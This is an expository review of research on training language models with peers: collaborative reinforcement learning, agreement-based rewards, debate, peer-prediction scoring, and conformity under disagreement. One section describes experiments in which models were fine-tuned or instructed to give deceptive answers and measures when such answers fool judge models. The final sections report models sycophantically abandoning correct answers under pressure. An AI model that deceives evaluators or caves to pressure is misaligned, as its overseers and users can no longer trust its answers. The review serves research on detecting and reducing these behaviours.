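Mishra and colleagues mainly score a pair by how often at least one of its members is right. Let p₁ be the weaker model's accuracy, p₂ the stronger model's, and p₁₂ the chance that both are right. Adding p₁ and p₂ counts the shared successes twice, so the chance that at least one is right is p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂. The pair's gain over its better member is therefore

(p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂) − p₂ = p₁ − p₁₂

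which is the chance that the weaker model is right where the stronger one is wrong.

If two models have accuracies of 0.6 and 0.7 and are both right with probability 0.5, at least one is right with probability 0.8, a gain of 0.1 over the stronger model alone. If their errors were independent, both would be right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the gain would be 0.18, so these two fail together more often than chance would predict. At these accuracies, the gain cannot exceed 0.3, because the stronger model is wrong only 30% of the time. In general, the gain is at most the weaker model's accuracy or the stronger model's error rate, whichever is smaller.

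The formula holds for any two models, however they were trained, and it shows that models can benefit less from working together after they learn from each other. Suppose each model in the example learned to solve every problem that its peer could already solve. The weaker model's accuracy would rise by 0.2 and the stronger's by 0.1, bringing both to 0.8. The chance that at least one is right would still be 0.8, so the pair would no longer do better than either model alone. CoRe's hints push the models towards this outcome, while its diversity terms push against it.

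### Team scores and solo scores

A model's own accuracy is the share of problems for which it gives the user the right answer. The "at least one" score is higher because it assumes that someone who already knows the answer picks from the candidates, so the paper calls it an oracle score. A majority vote doesn't require knowing the answer, but it can discard a right one. If the right answer is 6 and three models answer 6, 14/3 and 14/3, the problem counts as solved under the "at least one" score, but the vote gives 14/3.

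CoRe's best-known results are oracle scores, which count a problem as solved if any of four attempts, two per model, is correct. The scores are 99.54%, 92.08% and 79.65% on the mathematics tests GSM8K, MATH and AIME, and 77.34% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They come from two pairs of models, although the abstract attributes them all to one. A pair of Qwen models scored 99.54% on GSM8K but only 80.80% on MATH, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Ministral-3-3B-Reasoning produced the other three scores. The abstract also compares 99.54% with 82.50% for single-model training, which is one model's accuracy with one attempt. The version of the abstract on the conference's website omits the word "oracle".

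The full results include solo scores. The table gives them for the stronger model in each pair, with one attempt per problem, and the weaker models finished within about two points of their partners.

| Test and model | Before training | Trained alone | Trained with a peer | At least one of the pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 99.1% |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B | 33.6% | 57.1% | 71.7% | 79.4% |
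| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 16.1% | 19.5% |
| MATH, Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| AIME, Phi-4-mini | 11.9% | 53.9% | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| GPQA, Phi-4-mini | 10.4% | 46.4% | 67.8% | 70.2% |

Most of the improvement is in how well a model reasons alone. On MATH, the oracle score of Phi-4-mini and its peer rose by 29.2 points during training, and Phi-4-mini's own accuracy rose by 28.2. *How AI collaboration during training can improve reasoning* (2026), published by MBZUAI, the university where the researchers work, rightly emphasizes this individual gain.

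The size of the gain is less certain, because the starting scores look too low. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, report that an untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 93.6% on GSM8K, higher than CoRe's model of the same name scored after training. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, yet Phi-4-mini started at 10.4%. The models were probably failing to finish or to state their answers in the expected format, and training may have partly taught them to do so.

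The comparison between CoRe and training alone also does not isolate the effect of a peer, because the model trained alone used a different, earlier method, SD-E², which rewards one model for varied reasoning. The ablations include a "single model" row, but its figures are the solo scores of the Phi-4-mini that had trained with a peer.

The ablations set a minimum for the second round's contribution. Without that round, the pair's oracle scores with one attempt per model were 84.5% on MATH, 66.2% on AIME and 64.8% on GPQA. Phi-4-mini alone could have scored no higher, because a pair's oracle score can't be lower than its better member's accuracy. With the second round, Phi-4-mini alone scored 85.2%, 68.2% and 67.8%, so the round added at least 0.7, 2.0 and 3.0 points. Some of that gain could come from the extra attempt rather than the hint, and the GPQA test had only 90 questions.

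Mishra and colleagues tried majority voting once, on AIME, after adding a third, larger model. The best single model scored 78.45%, the vote 81.20% and the oracle 82.60%. The vote solved about five more of the 193 test problems than the best model did.

### Training directly on a peer's solutions

In HACPO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, two models each write eight solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and both models train on all sixteen, including the wrong ones. Neither model sees the other's work in its prompt, so neither can come to depend on it as a hint.

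Simply pooling the models' solutions lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 78.9% to 69.1%. One cause is the group-relative advantage, which scores each solution against the group's average reward. If a weak model solves 30% of problems and a strong one 60%, the pooled baseline is 0.45, so the weak model's solutions score 0.15 too low and the strong model's 0.15 too high. HACPO corrects this by rescaling the peer's rewards. For the weak model, it multiplies the strong model's average by 0.3/0.6, which brings the baseline back to 0.3.

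The same ratio controls how much each model learns from the other. The strong model's solutions count double when the weak model trains on them, and the weak model's solutions count half when the strong model does. HACPO also gives less weight to solutions the learner would be unlikely to write, and limits their influence further as each round of updates goes on.

The table shows each model's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests when it answers alone. The models trained alone used GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. A model trained alone with twice the attempts learns from as many solutions as one trained with HACPO.

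| Model | Peer | Before training | Alone | Alone, twice the attempts | Simple pooling | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.8% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 42.5% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 41.2% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 52.6% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.5% | 68.4% | 69.1% | 58.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 78.9% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 69.1% | 81.8% |

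This is better evidence of solo improvement than CoRe's, because the comparison holds the number of training solutions constant. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the first pair's experiment five times. On a set of 500 MATH problems, HACPO beat solo training that used twice the attempts in every run, by an average of 2.8 points for the small model and 2.9 for the large one. The largest gain in the table is partly due to a weak baseline, since GRPO alone brought Qwen3-4B to 71.7%.

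The stronger 4B model improved too, although its 1.7B peer was worse overall. The 1.7B model had a higher success rate on 8.4% of the training problems, including some that the 4B model never solved. The gain formula counts these cases, but here the 4B model can learn from them.

Training both models together also mattered. When the 4B model stayed frozen in its untrained state, the 1.7B model reached 45.2%, lower than the 46.7% it reached alone. Training the 4B model first and then teaching the 1.7B model to match its output gave 46.0%.

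### Exchanging comments before answering alone

Peer models can also criticise each other's solutions. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning*, then tested each one alone. In their method, ILR, models cooperate on hard questions and compete on easy ones, as the researchers believe pupils do.

The models estimate difficulty themselves. They rank questions in random batches of ten, from 0.1 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and the average over many rankings is the question's difficulty, D. A model's ability, γ, is its accuracy on 1,000 held-out questions. Its estimated chance of solving a question alone comes from item response theory, a method for analysing exams:

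1 / (1 + e^(−1.7(γ − D)))

Llama-3.1-8B has an ability of 0.59, and Qwen2.5-7B has an ability of 0.75. On a question of difficulty 0.9, their estimated chances of answering correctly are 0.37 and 0.44. The average is below 0.5, so they cooperate. On a question of difficulty 0.5, their chances are 0.54 and 0.60. The average is now above 0.5, so they compete.

In the exchange, each model writes a solution, comments on its peer's solution, and then writes an updated answer. Each model is prompted to identify steps in its peer's work that could help when the two cooperate, and the strengths and weaknesses of its opponent's ideas when they compete. Neither model gains at the other's expense in either mode, so the modes differ only in the wording of the prompt.

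ILR uses the known answer to choose whether a model learns from its draft or its revision. It keeps the draft if the draft was right and the revision wrong, and otherwise keeps the revision. This prevents a bad comment from teaching a model to abandon a correct answer. Without known answers, the method would need another way to choose, such as agreement between peers. The model trains on the chosen solution as a response to the question alone, so it practises answering without a peer.

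A separate scoring model scores each solution, and ILR adjusts that score using the peer's scores. It subtracts the peer's average score on the same question from the solution's score, divides the difference by the range of the peer's scores, and adds the result to the original score. With two models, the adjustment can't exceed 1 in either direction. If the peer's scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8, their average is 5 and their range is 6, so a solution scoring 8 gets 8 + 3/6 = 8.5.

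In ordinary GRPO, this adjustment should change very little. Suppose a model's own three solutions score 8, 5 and 2, and the adjustment changes these scores to 8.5, 5 and 1.5. The group-relative advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 both before and after. The adjustment has an effect only when it reaches its cap, which happened for about 2% to 7% of rewards.

### How much the exchange helps

Lin and colleagues trained three models in pairs. These are the models' average accuracies when working alone on five mathematics benchmarks, over five runs. Each model's result is from the better of its two pairings.

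| Model | Before training | GRPO alone | Best single-model method | ILR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 37.7% | 38.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 52.3% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.7% | 56.2% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

ILR scores 1.5 to 2.7 points higher than the best single-model method. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly ±0.5 to ±0.9 for ILR and ±1.0 to ±1.5 for GRPO, so the gain is clear for Llama but less clear for the Qwen models. Extra sampling doesn't explain the improvement. In a single run, doubling the number of attempts raised Llama's GRPO score only from 38.4% to 38.6%, while ILR reached 41.5%. When Llama's peer was a copy of itself with a different prompt, the two copies reached 39.7% and 40.1%, so a different model seems to be a more useful peer, but a copy provides much of the benefit. Training all three models together added another 0.5 to 1.0 points.

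The ablations, also single runs, make it harder to tell which part of ILR works. Across the six combinations of model and peer, the full method beat GRPO by an average of 1.8 points. Using the exchange with ordinary rewards beat GRPO by 0.5 points, as did using the adjusted rewards without the exchange. Most of the benefit therefore appeared only when the two were combined, even though the reward adjustment should have almost no effect. Chance may account for part of this result.

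The evidence for letting ILR choose between cooperation and competition is also weak. Llama scored 41.5% when ILR chose, compared with 40.2% both when the models always cooperated and when they always competed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.4% when ILR chose and 54.5% with a fixed 20% share of cooperation.

Stronger models benefited from training with weaker ones. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 58.0% after training with Llama, the weakest of the three, and 58.2% after training with Qwen2.5-7B. But discussing problems with Llama at answering time slightly lowered its score. Before any training, Qwen2.5-14B solved 81.2% of the 500 MATH problems alone, 79.8% after the three-stage exchange with Llama, and 79.2% after an ordinary debate in which each model only read the other's answer. Llama rose from 49.8% alone to 62.0% after the exchange and 66.2% after the debate. After ILR training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 81.8%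 alone and 80.4% after the exchange.

The difference probably arises because training uses known answers, which prevent a weak peer from replacing a correct draft with a wrong revision. At answering time, the model has to choose between its draft and its revision without knowing the correct answer. Salem Lahlou, a co-author of CoRe, told MBZUAI that it is still an open question when collaboration works better in training than at answering time. The results for Qwen2.5-14B suggest that this depends partly on whether there is a way to check the answer.

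### Models that still need the discussion

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve the discussion itself. The models first answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and answer again for one or more further turns. A majority vote decides the final answer. A separate model, called a verifier, scores every answer by estimating whether it is correct, and the models see these scores during the discussion.

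The main version of the reward also gives a model credit for the group's later answers. With two turns and no discounting, the reward for a model's first answer is the average of that answer's score and the mean score of all the models' second answers. If the first answer scores 0.4 and the second answers average 0.9, the reward is 0.65. A wrong first answer can therefore still earn a reward if it contains an idea that the other models can use.

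Park and colleagues use a simple game to argue that the models have to learn together. In the game, answering independently earns a model 0.6 in each of two turns, while contributing a partial idea in the first turn earns only 0.4. If both models contribute, each earns 1 in the second turn. Contributing is worthwhile only if the other model does so at least half the time. A model that trains with a fixed partner that contributes less often than that will learn to work alone.

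The training improved the discussions but not the individual models. Given only the question, Phi-3-mini solved 60.9% of GSM8K problems before training and 60.4% or 61.1% afterwards, depending on which turn of the discussion it was trained for. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, accuracy was 45.1% before and 45.8% or 45.3% after.

The skill of discussing carried over to a new task. When three copies of the model trained on ANLI discussed GSM8K problems, the accuracy of their vote rose from 67.7% on the first turn to 72.0% on the third. Untrained copies started at the same level and fell to 64.0%. Part of the skill may be using the verifier's scores, which were right about 91% of the time on GSM8K. Replacing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on 1,280 of the best discussions between untrained models lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

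Lin and colleagues also trained their three models with MAPoRL and tested them alone, but got a very different result. Llama rose from 34.0% to 39.9%, Qwen2.5-7B from 50.8% to 53.3%, and Qwen2.5-14B from 54.7% to 57.6%, each within about a point of its score after ILR training. The most likely explanation is a difference in what the training updated. In their main experiment, Park and colleagues deliberately left the first turn untrained and kept separate trained weights for each later turn, so the models never practised answering a question without first seeing a discussion.

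## Can agreement between models replace a correct answer as the reward?

Most of the peer methods above relied on a program supplied with the right answer. But many questions have no answer key, because writing one costs too much or nobody available can solve the problem. Agreement is an appealing substitute because it requires only extra samples, and a majority vote over several attempts is often more accurate than a single attempt.

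Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses a model's majority vote as the reward. The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers 3(x − 2) = 12 twelve times, getting the wrong answer, x = 14/3, seven times and the right answer, x = 6, five times. The wrong answer is the most common, so it gets the reward. The group-relative advantages are +0.85 for each wrong answer and −1.18 for each right one, so the update makes the mistake more common.

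In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) analysed this process in a simplified setting with one right answer and one wrong one. Training drives the chance of a right answer to 1 if it starts above 1/2, and to 0 if it starts below. A model that is right 60% of the time on every question would therefore end up answering every question correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest has the same average accuracy, but would end up answering only half of them correctly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the result a "self-consistent illusion" and blame it for the collapse in accuracy that often follows long training of this kind.

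### How often models make the same mistake

A second model can correct the first only where their mistakes differ. Before the experiment's reinforcement learning began, Yang and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to pairs of models, and each model answered each problem once.

| Pair | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Both wrong with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and itself | 19.0% | 25.4% | 5.2% |
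| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% |

The last column matters most for a reward based on agreement, because two models that make different mistakes won't agree on a wrong answer. Qwen and Llama gave the same wrong answer to only nine of the 500 problems. When they agreed, they were right about 96% of the time, compared with 91% when two Qwen samples agreed. Their errors were still strongly correlated. They were both right or both wrong on 71% of problems, compared with about 49% if their errors had been independent.

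These problems also make agreement look more reliable than it would on multiple-choice questions. A wrong answer here can be almost any number or expression, so two wrong answers are unlikely to match by chance. On a question with four options, two models that each pick a wrong option at random will agree a third of the time.

### Agreement reached by debate

*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between models, but has them debate any differences first. Three models answer a question. If their answers differ, each model identifies what could be wrong with its own answer and a flaw in each of the other two solutions, then defends or changes its answer. A model that changes its answer must add at least one new step of reasoning. The debate lasts up to five rounds, and a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement.

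One model then trains with GRPO to reach the agreed answer by itself. The reward for a response of L tokens is

2 × (1 if it matches the agreed answer) + 0.5 × (1 if the format is right) + 0.5 × exp(−L/120)

A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens therefore earns 2.68 if it matches the answer the debate settled on and 0.68 if it doesn't, whether or not that answer is correct. The method also saves a condensed version of the debaters' reasoning, but the reward uses nothing from the debate except its final answer.

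The table shows accuracy on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the GSM8K school problems, and on GSM8K itself.

| Model | GSM-Plus, before | GSM-Plus, three-model debate | GSM-Plus, after training | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 53.3% | 55.9% | 62.8% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 84.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 74.2% | 74.7% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
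| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.9% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% | 72.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 81.7% | 86.8% |

After training, every model answering alone beat the three-model debate on GSM-Plus, by an average of 2.4 points. The six models trained only on GSM8K also all improved on GSM-Plus, by an average of 5.1 points based on the individual results (the paper's text gives 5.8). Five of them improved on a test of common sense, while the smallest lost 2.2 points.

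A second round of debate and training raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points and often lowered it. The smallest model lost 2.8 of the 13.9 points it had gained on GSM-Plus. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the losses to forgetting. They found that sampling more conservatively during training reduced both the forgetting and the model's drift from its earlier version.

It isn't clear how much the debate contributes, because the experiments include no model trained on a plain vote among independent answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 51.6% on GSM-Plus when trained only on questions that had led to a debate, and 55.9% when the training set also included questions on which the models had agreed immediately. The larger set may have helped simply because it was larger, but the questions with immediate agreement were clearly useful too.

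Debate can also make agreement less informative. With an ordinary debate prompt, models often dropped a correct answer and copied a peer's confident wrong one. If two models copy a third, their unanimous answer reflects only one model's judgment. The structured prompt cut the rate of such switches on GSM-Plus from 0.28 to 0.13, so a fair number remain in the training signal.

### Learning from a joint answer

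Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a chain of answers in place of a debate. Three small models answer a question in random order, each reading the answers before its own. The last response serves as the joint answer. For each earlier response y, the method (PST) computes

r = log P(joint answer | question, y) − log P(joint answer | question)

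using the probabilities of the model that wrote y. That model then trains to reproduce y, with its loss multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). If y makes the joint answer about 20 times more likely, r is 3 and the weight is 0.27. If y makes it about 20 times less likely, r is −3 and the weight is 0.73. The last model trains on its own response at full weight.

So the largest updates go to the responses that are least informative about the joint answer. Feng and colleagues describe these updates as corrections, but the loss raises the probability of y itself. Taken literally, the loss trains a model to imitate its least helpful responses most strongly. The method may instead work because most of the responses come from models that have just read their peers' answers, and because every model has a chance to answer last in the chain. No experiment keeps the chain of answers while removing or reversing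 the weights, so the results can't show that the weights help.

These are average accuracies for the three models, Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, each answering alone:

| Test | Before training | Trained on own answers | Trained on majority-vote answers | PST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq (simultaneous equations) | 15.6% | 15.3% | 15.6% | 18.6% |
| MATH-500-Numeric | 26.0% | 26.6% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
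| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 64.5% | 64.7% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

All nine combinations of model and test improved. This is better evidence than any single gain, because scores varied by one to three points between repeated runs. But the models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, so the results only show improvement on questions they had practised. Feng and colleagues leave testing on new questions to future work. The gains also levelled off over the five passes through the data.

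The same experiments show how a vote can fail when models differ in skill. Before training, a majority vote among the three models scored 15.1% on SimulEq, 25.8% on MATH-500-Numeric and 72.9% on MultiArith, while Qwen2.5-1.5B alone scored 21.4%, 32.6% and 85.8%. A reward for matching that vote would often have penalised the best model for correct answers. Feng and colleagues report that after PST the best single model beat the original three-model vote, but Qwen already did so before training.

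### Rewarding agreement with a separate model

Co-RL trains two models using each other's most common answers as the target. Each model answers a question 12 times without seeing the other's work, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the other model's most common answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates both models. Because a model's target comes from the other model, it can't directly reinforce its own most common mistake.

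Yang and colleagues extended their simplified analysis to this exchange. Let p and q be the two models' initial chances of answering a question correctly. If p + q is greater than 1, both models end up always right, and if it is less than 1, both end up always wrong. If they start at 0.9 and 0.2, both end up always right, whereas the weaker model would have ended up always wrong if it had followed its own votes.

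The paper emphasises this benefit, but the theorem also shows a matching drawback. If the models start at 0.7 and 0.2, both end up wrong, although the first would have become always right by following its own votes. Compared with separate self-voting, the exchange doubles the share of starting pairs from which both models become right, from a quarter to half, but it also doubles the share from which both become wrong. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often one model is very reliable where the other is weak.

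The theorem describes a worse case than real questions, which have many possible wrong answers. If Llama's vote goes to a wrong answer that Qwen never gives, all of Qwen's answers earn 0, so every advantage is zero and the question does not change Qwen. The exchange does harm when both models give the same wrong answer, which was rare in the measurements above.

The main experiments paired Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. In the Co-RL+ version, one model in each pair also trained on reworded questions. All models trained on mathematics, and the figures are averages over seven tests of mathematics, coding and science.

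| Model | Before training | Own votes (TTRL) | Co-RL+ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Surprisingly, agreement did slightly better than an answer key. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lead comes entirely from GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, where training on correct answers left the model at 24.2%, about the level of guessing. On the other six tests, the model trained with the answer key averaged 63.5% and the Co-RL+ model 62.8%. For the other three models, agreement training still leads by about one point without GPQA. The safest reading is that the peer's vote was right often enough on these problems to work about as well as the key.

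The extra model doesn't explain Co-RL's gain over self-voting. Yang and colleagues also trained both models in each pair with self-voting, each on its own votes, and then combined their answers. The combined vote was still 2.0 to 3.1 points more accurate for pairs trained with Co-RL. Training both models at once helped, as it did with HACPO. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained alongside Qwen2.5-3B, but 55.8% when the smaller model only supplied rewards.

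The largest differences appeared late in training. Under self-voting, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy collapsed and Llama-3.1-8B's declined steadily. By the end, the Co-RL models were about 22 points ahead on MATH-500. In the scores behind the table, the gaps on that test are only 2.0 and 4.6 points, so the self-voting scores probably come from models saved before the decline.

Variety between the models seems to delay unanimity. By the end of training, pairs from the same family voted for the same answer on 79.8% of questions, pairs from different families on 68.4%, and pairs that also used reworded questions on 60.4%. Across twelve training runs, less agreement went with a larger gain over self-voting (a correlation of 0.88). But the runs covered the training data only twice, so they don't establish that varied pairs avoid unanimity indefinitely. Under the theorem, any pair whose chances don't add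 up to exactly 1 eventually becomes unanimous, and once a model gives the same answer every time, agreement provides no further training signal.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Co-RL would give the full reward to two models that answered "6" to every question. Peer prediction, a technique from economics for encouraging honest reports when nobody can check them, gives no credit for such agreement because it rewards an answer for the information it provides about other answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used it to evaluate and train language models.

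The method scores one model's answer, the source, with the help of an answer from another model, the target. A further model, called the expert, estimates how likely the target is, with and without reading the source. The source's score is

log Pr(target given source) − log Pr(target)

Suppose the target is x = 6, and the expert gives it a probability of 0.25 after reading only the question. If a clear solution from the source raises this to 0.5, the source scores log(0.5/0.25) = +0.69. If a misleading solution lowers it to 0.125, the source scores log(0.125/0.25) = −0.69. The final score averages these values over the available targets and experts. In practice, the expert first reads three earlier questions with both models' answers, and a program calculates the probability of the target's full text, including its reasoning.

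PST scores responses with the same difference of logarithms, but it trains models to imitate high-scoring responses less, while Qiu and colleagues train models to prefer them.

### Why honesty pays, in theory

Suppose two models answer a question with two options. Each model privately favours each option half the time, and their private answers match 68% of the time. If the source is honest, the expert gives the option the source reports a probability of 0.68 and the other 0.32, compared with 0.5 each before the report. The source's expected score is then 0.68 × log(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × log(0.32/0.5), or about +0.07. If the source reports the opposite of its private answer while the expert's probabilities still assume honest reports, its expected score is about −0.21.

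The honesty theorem generalises this example. It assumes a shared prior, meaning that all the models, including the expert, assign the same probabilities to every combination of private answers. Honest reporting by everyone is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so no model can raise its expected score by changing its own behaviour while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The proof relies on an honest source's expected score being equal to the mutual information between its answer and the target, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Rewriting an answer can remove information about the target but can't add any.

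Models with different training data won't share a prior exactly. A second theorem lets priors differ, provided that the participants and the experts all come from the same population and their disagreements have a limit. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, because a lie designed to exploit one expert's peculiar beliefs gains little against a varied crowd. The required numbers are

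16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

In this formula, I limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L limits how far two priors can differ, ε is the most a model could gain by lying, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I and L both equal to 1, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and about 1,500 experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so evidence that the method works at that scale has to come from the experiment's results.

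### Restoring truthfulness with a tiny expert

Qiu and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to restore its truthfulness without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, served as the expert. The researchers used its scores to build 120,000 preference pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and trained the less truthful model on these pairs with DPO.

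The method recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than preference pairs based on direct verdicts from the same small model or from a seven-billion-parameter judge. It had little effect on a Llama model without the deceptive training, so it seems to have restored knowledge the deceptively trained model already had. Three of the four participants were honest, which also made the deceptive answers easier to identify.

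In separate tests, the researchers varied the size of the expert from 0.135 to 7 billion parameters and used participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion. They measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones by the same model. Resistance to deception grew as the size gap widened, and the method worked even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Judges became less resistant as the gap widened, since stronger models could fool them.

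The proposed explanation is that a capable expert can work out the likely answer without help, so the source has little effect on its prediction. A weak expert depends on the source, so a good source is much more valuable to it and a misleading one much more harmful. The pattern also appeared when the participants came from different model families, when honest and deceptive participants were equal in number, and when the deceptive model had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback.

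Rewarding agreement between models tends to favor honest answers over deceptive ones, but not always. When honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, a 0.5B expert model scored the honest version higher 80.3% of the time, and a 7B expert did so 74.1% of the time. A 3B expert did so only 44.3% of the time, which is worse than chance.

### When honest answers are wrong

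The theorem shows that honesty is one equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out others with equally high scores. In the two-option example, if both models always reported the opposite of what they believed and the expert knew this, their answers would still match 68% of the time and get the same score of +0.07. Models that start out reporting honestly are unlikely to end up doing this, but the score alone wouldn't prevent it.

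The guarantee also applies only when a single model starts lying. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7B expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two members were deceptive. With a 0.36B expert, honest answers scored higher until three members were deceptive, when the results became mixed.

Correlated errors are a more basic problem because they can occur even when every model is honest. Under the theorem, an answer is honest if it matches the model's private belief, even if that belief is false. If the target in the algebra example is the incorrect answer 14/3, a source that makes the same mistake could raise the expert's probability from 0.25 to 0.5 and score +0.69, while a source with the right answer could lower it to 0.125 and score −0.69. Training on that pair would teach the model the error.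 Models that learned from much of the same text are likely to share some misconceptions, and adding more such models to the pool would make the wrong preference more consistent.

In a partial reply, Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can help an expert predict other models' mistakes, much as a person who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. For example, if a solution emphasizes multiplying both terms by 3, the expert might predict that a weaker model will miss that step. This requires the expert to understand both the solution and the likely error, which may be difficult for a model chosen because it is weak.

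For individual answers, scores correlated only weakly with correctness, at 0.19 with a 0.5B expert, −0.04 with a 3B expert and −0.16 with a 7B expert. The verdicts of a 7B judge reached 0.24. Even a useful score tends to have a low correlation with a right-or-wrong label, but that doesn't explain the negative correlations. Averages over whole subjects gave correlations of about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, so the scores were most reliable in subjects where answer keys are easiest to write. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers.

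## When a model hears disagreement, does it change its mind for good reasons?

Critique only helps if a model moves towards the truth when given a reason and keeps a correct answer when someone merely objects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of message. A pressure message expresses disagreement without adding information, as in "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" An evidence message adds something relevant to the question, such as a note from a reference work. A model that has correctly solved 3(x − 2) = 12 should ignore a pressure message. A model that answered 14/3 should change its answer when a critic reminds it that the 3 multiplies both terms.

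Two messages with the same wording can also deserve different responses, because some sources are more reliable than others. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) says that a model facing disagreement should resist mere pressure, update on a reliable source and reject an unreliable one. A model that has learned never to revise its answers fails to update when it should, since the people who disagree with it are sometimes right.

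Researchers usually measure updating by counting how often answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability p. If it abandons a right answer with probability h and repairs a wrong one with probability b, its accuracy changes by

(1 − p)b − ph

If a model gets 80% of its first answers right, then abandons 10% of those and corrects 30% of the wrong ones after hearing disagreement, its accuracy changes by 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02. It loses two percentage points even though it is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. At the same rates, a model with higher initial accuracy would lose more.

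Like tests of critique and revision, counts of changed answers need a control in which the model tries again without outside comment. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares three conditions: the model reconsiders alone, sees only its peers' answers, or reads their full reasoning. In 487 cases on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, a model kept its answer in the first two conditions and adopted a peer's answer only after reading the full reasoning. Some of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but others replaced a right answer with a wrong one or one wrong answer with another.

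### Reasons that support nothing

A second experiment in the same paper held the wrong answer fixed and varied what a single peer said in its favour. Models adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when they saw only the answer and 64.8% when the peer asserted it. Reasoning that was invalid or had no bearing on the question raised the rate to 78.2%, and wrong reasoning specific to the question raised it to 87.0%. So models do respond to reasons, but even an argument that didn't support the answer raised the rate by about 13 points over assertion alone. Every version included an instruction to answer again, which may have encouraged some of the changes.

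*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models and also found that a stated reason moves them more than a confident tone, which tends to make them more resistant. Each additional peer that gave a wrong answer made models more likely to adopt it. When the whole group was wrong, models that abandoned their answer switched to the option their peers had named 83.6% of the time on MMLU, the original version of the test, and 89.4% of the time on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. If these changes had been random, the new answers would have been spread over the other options.

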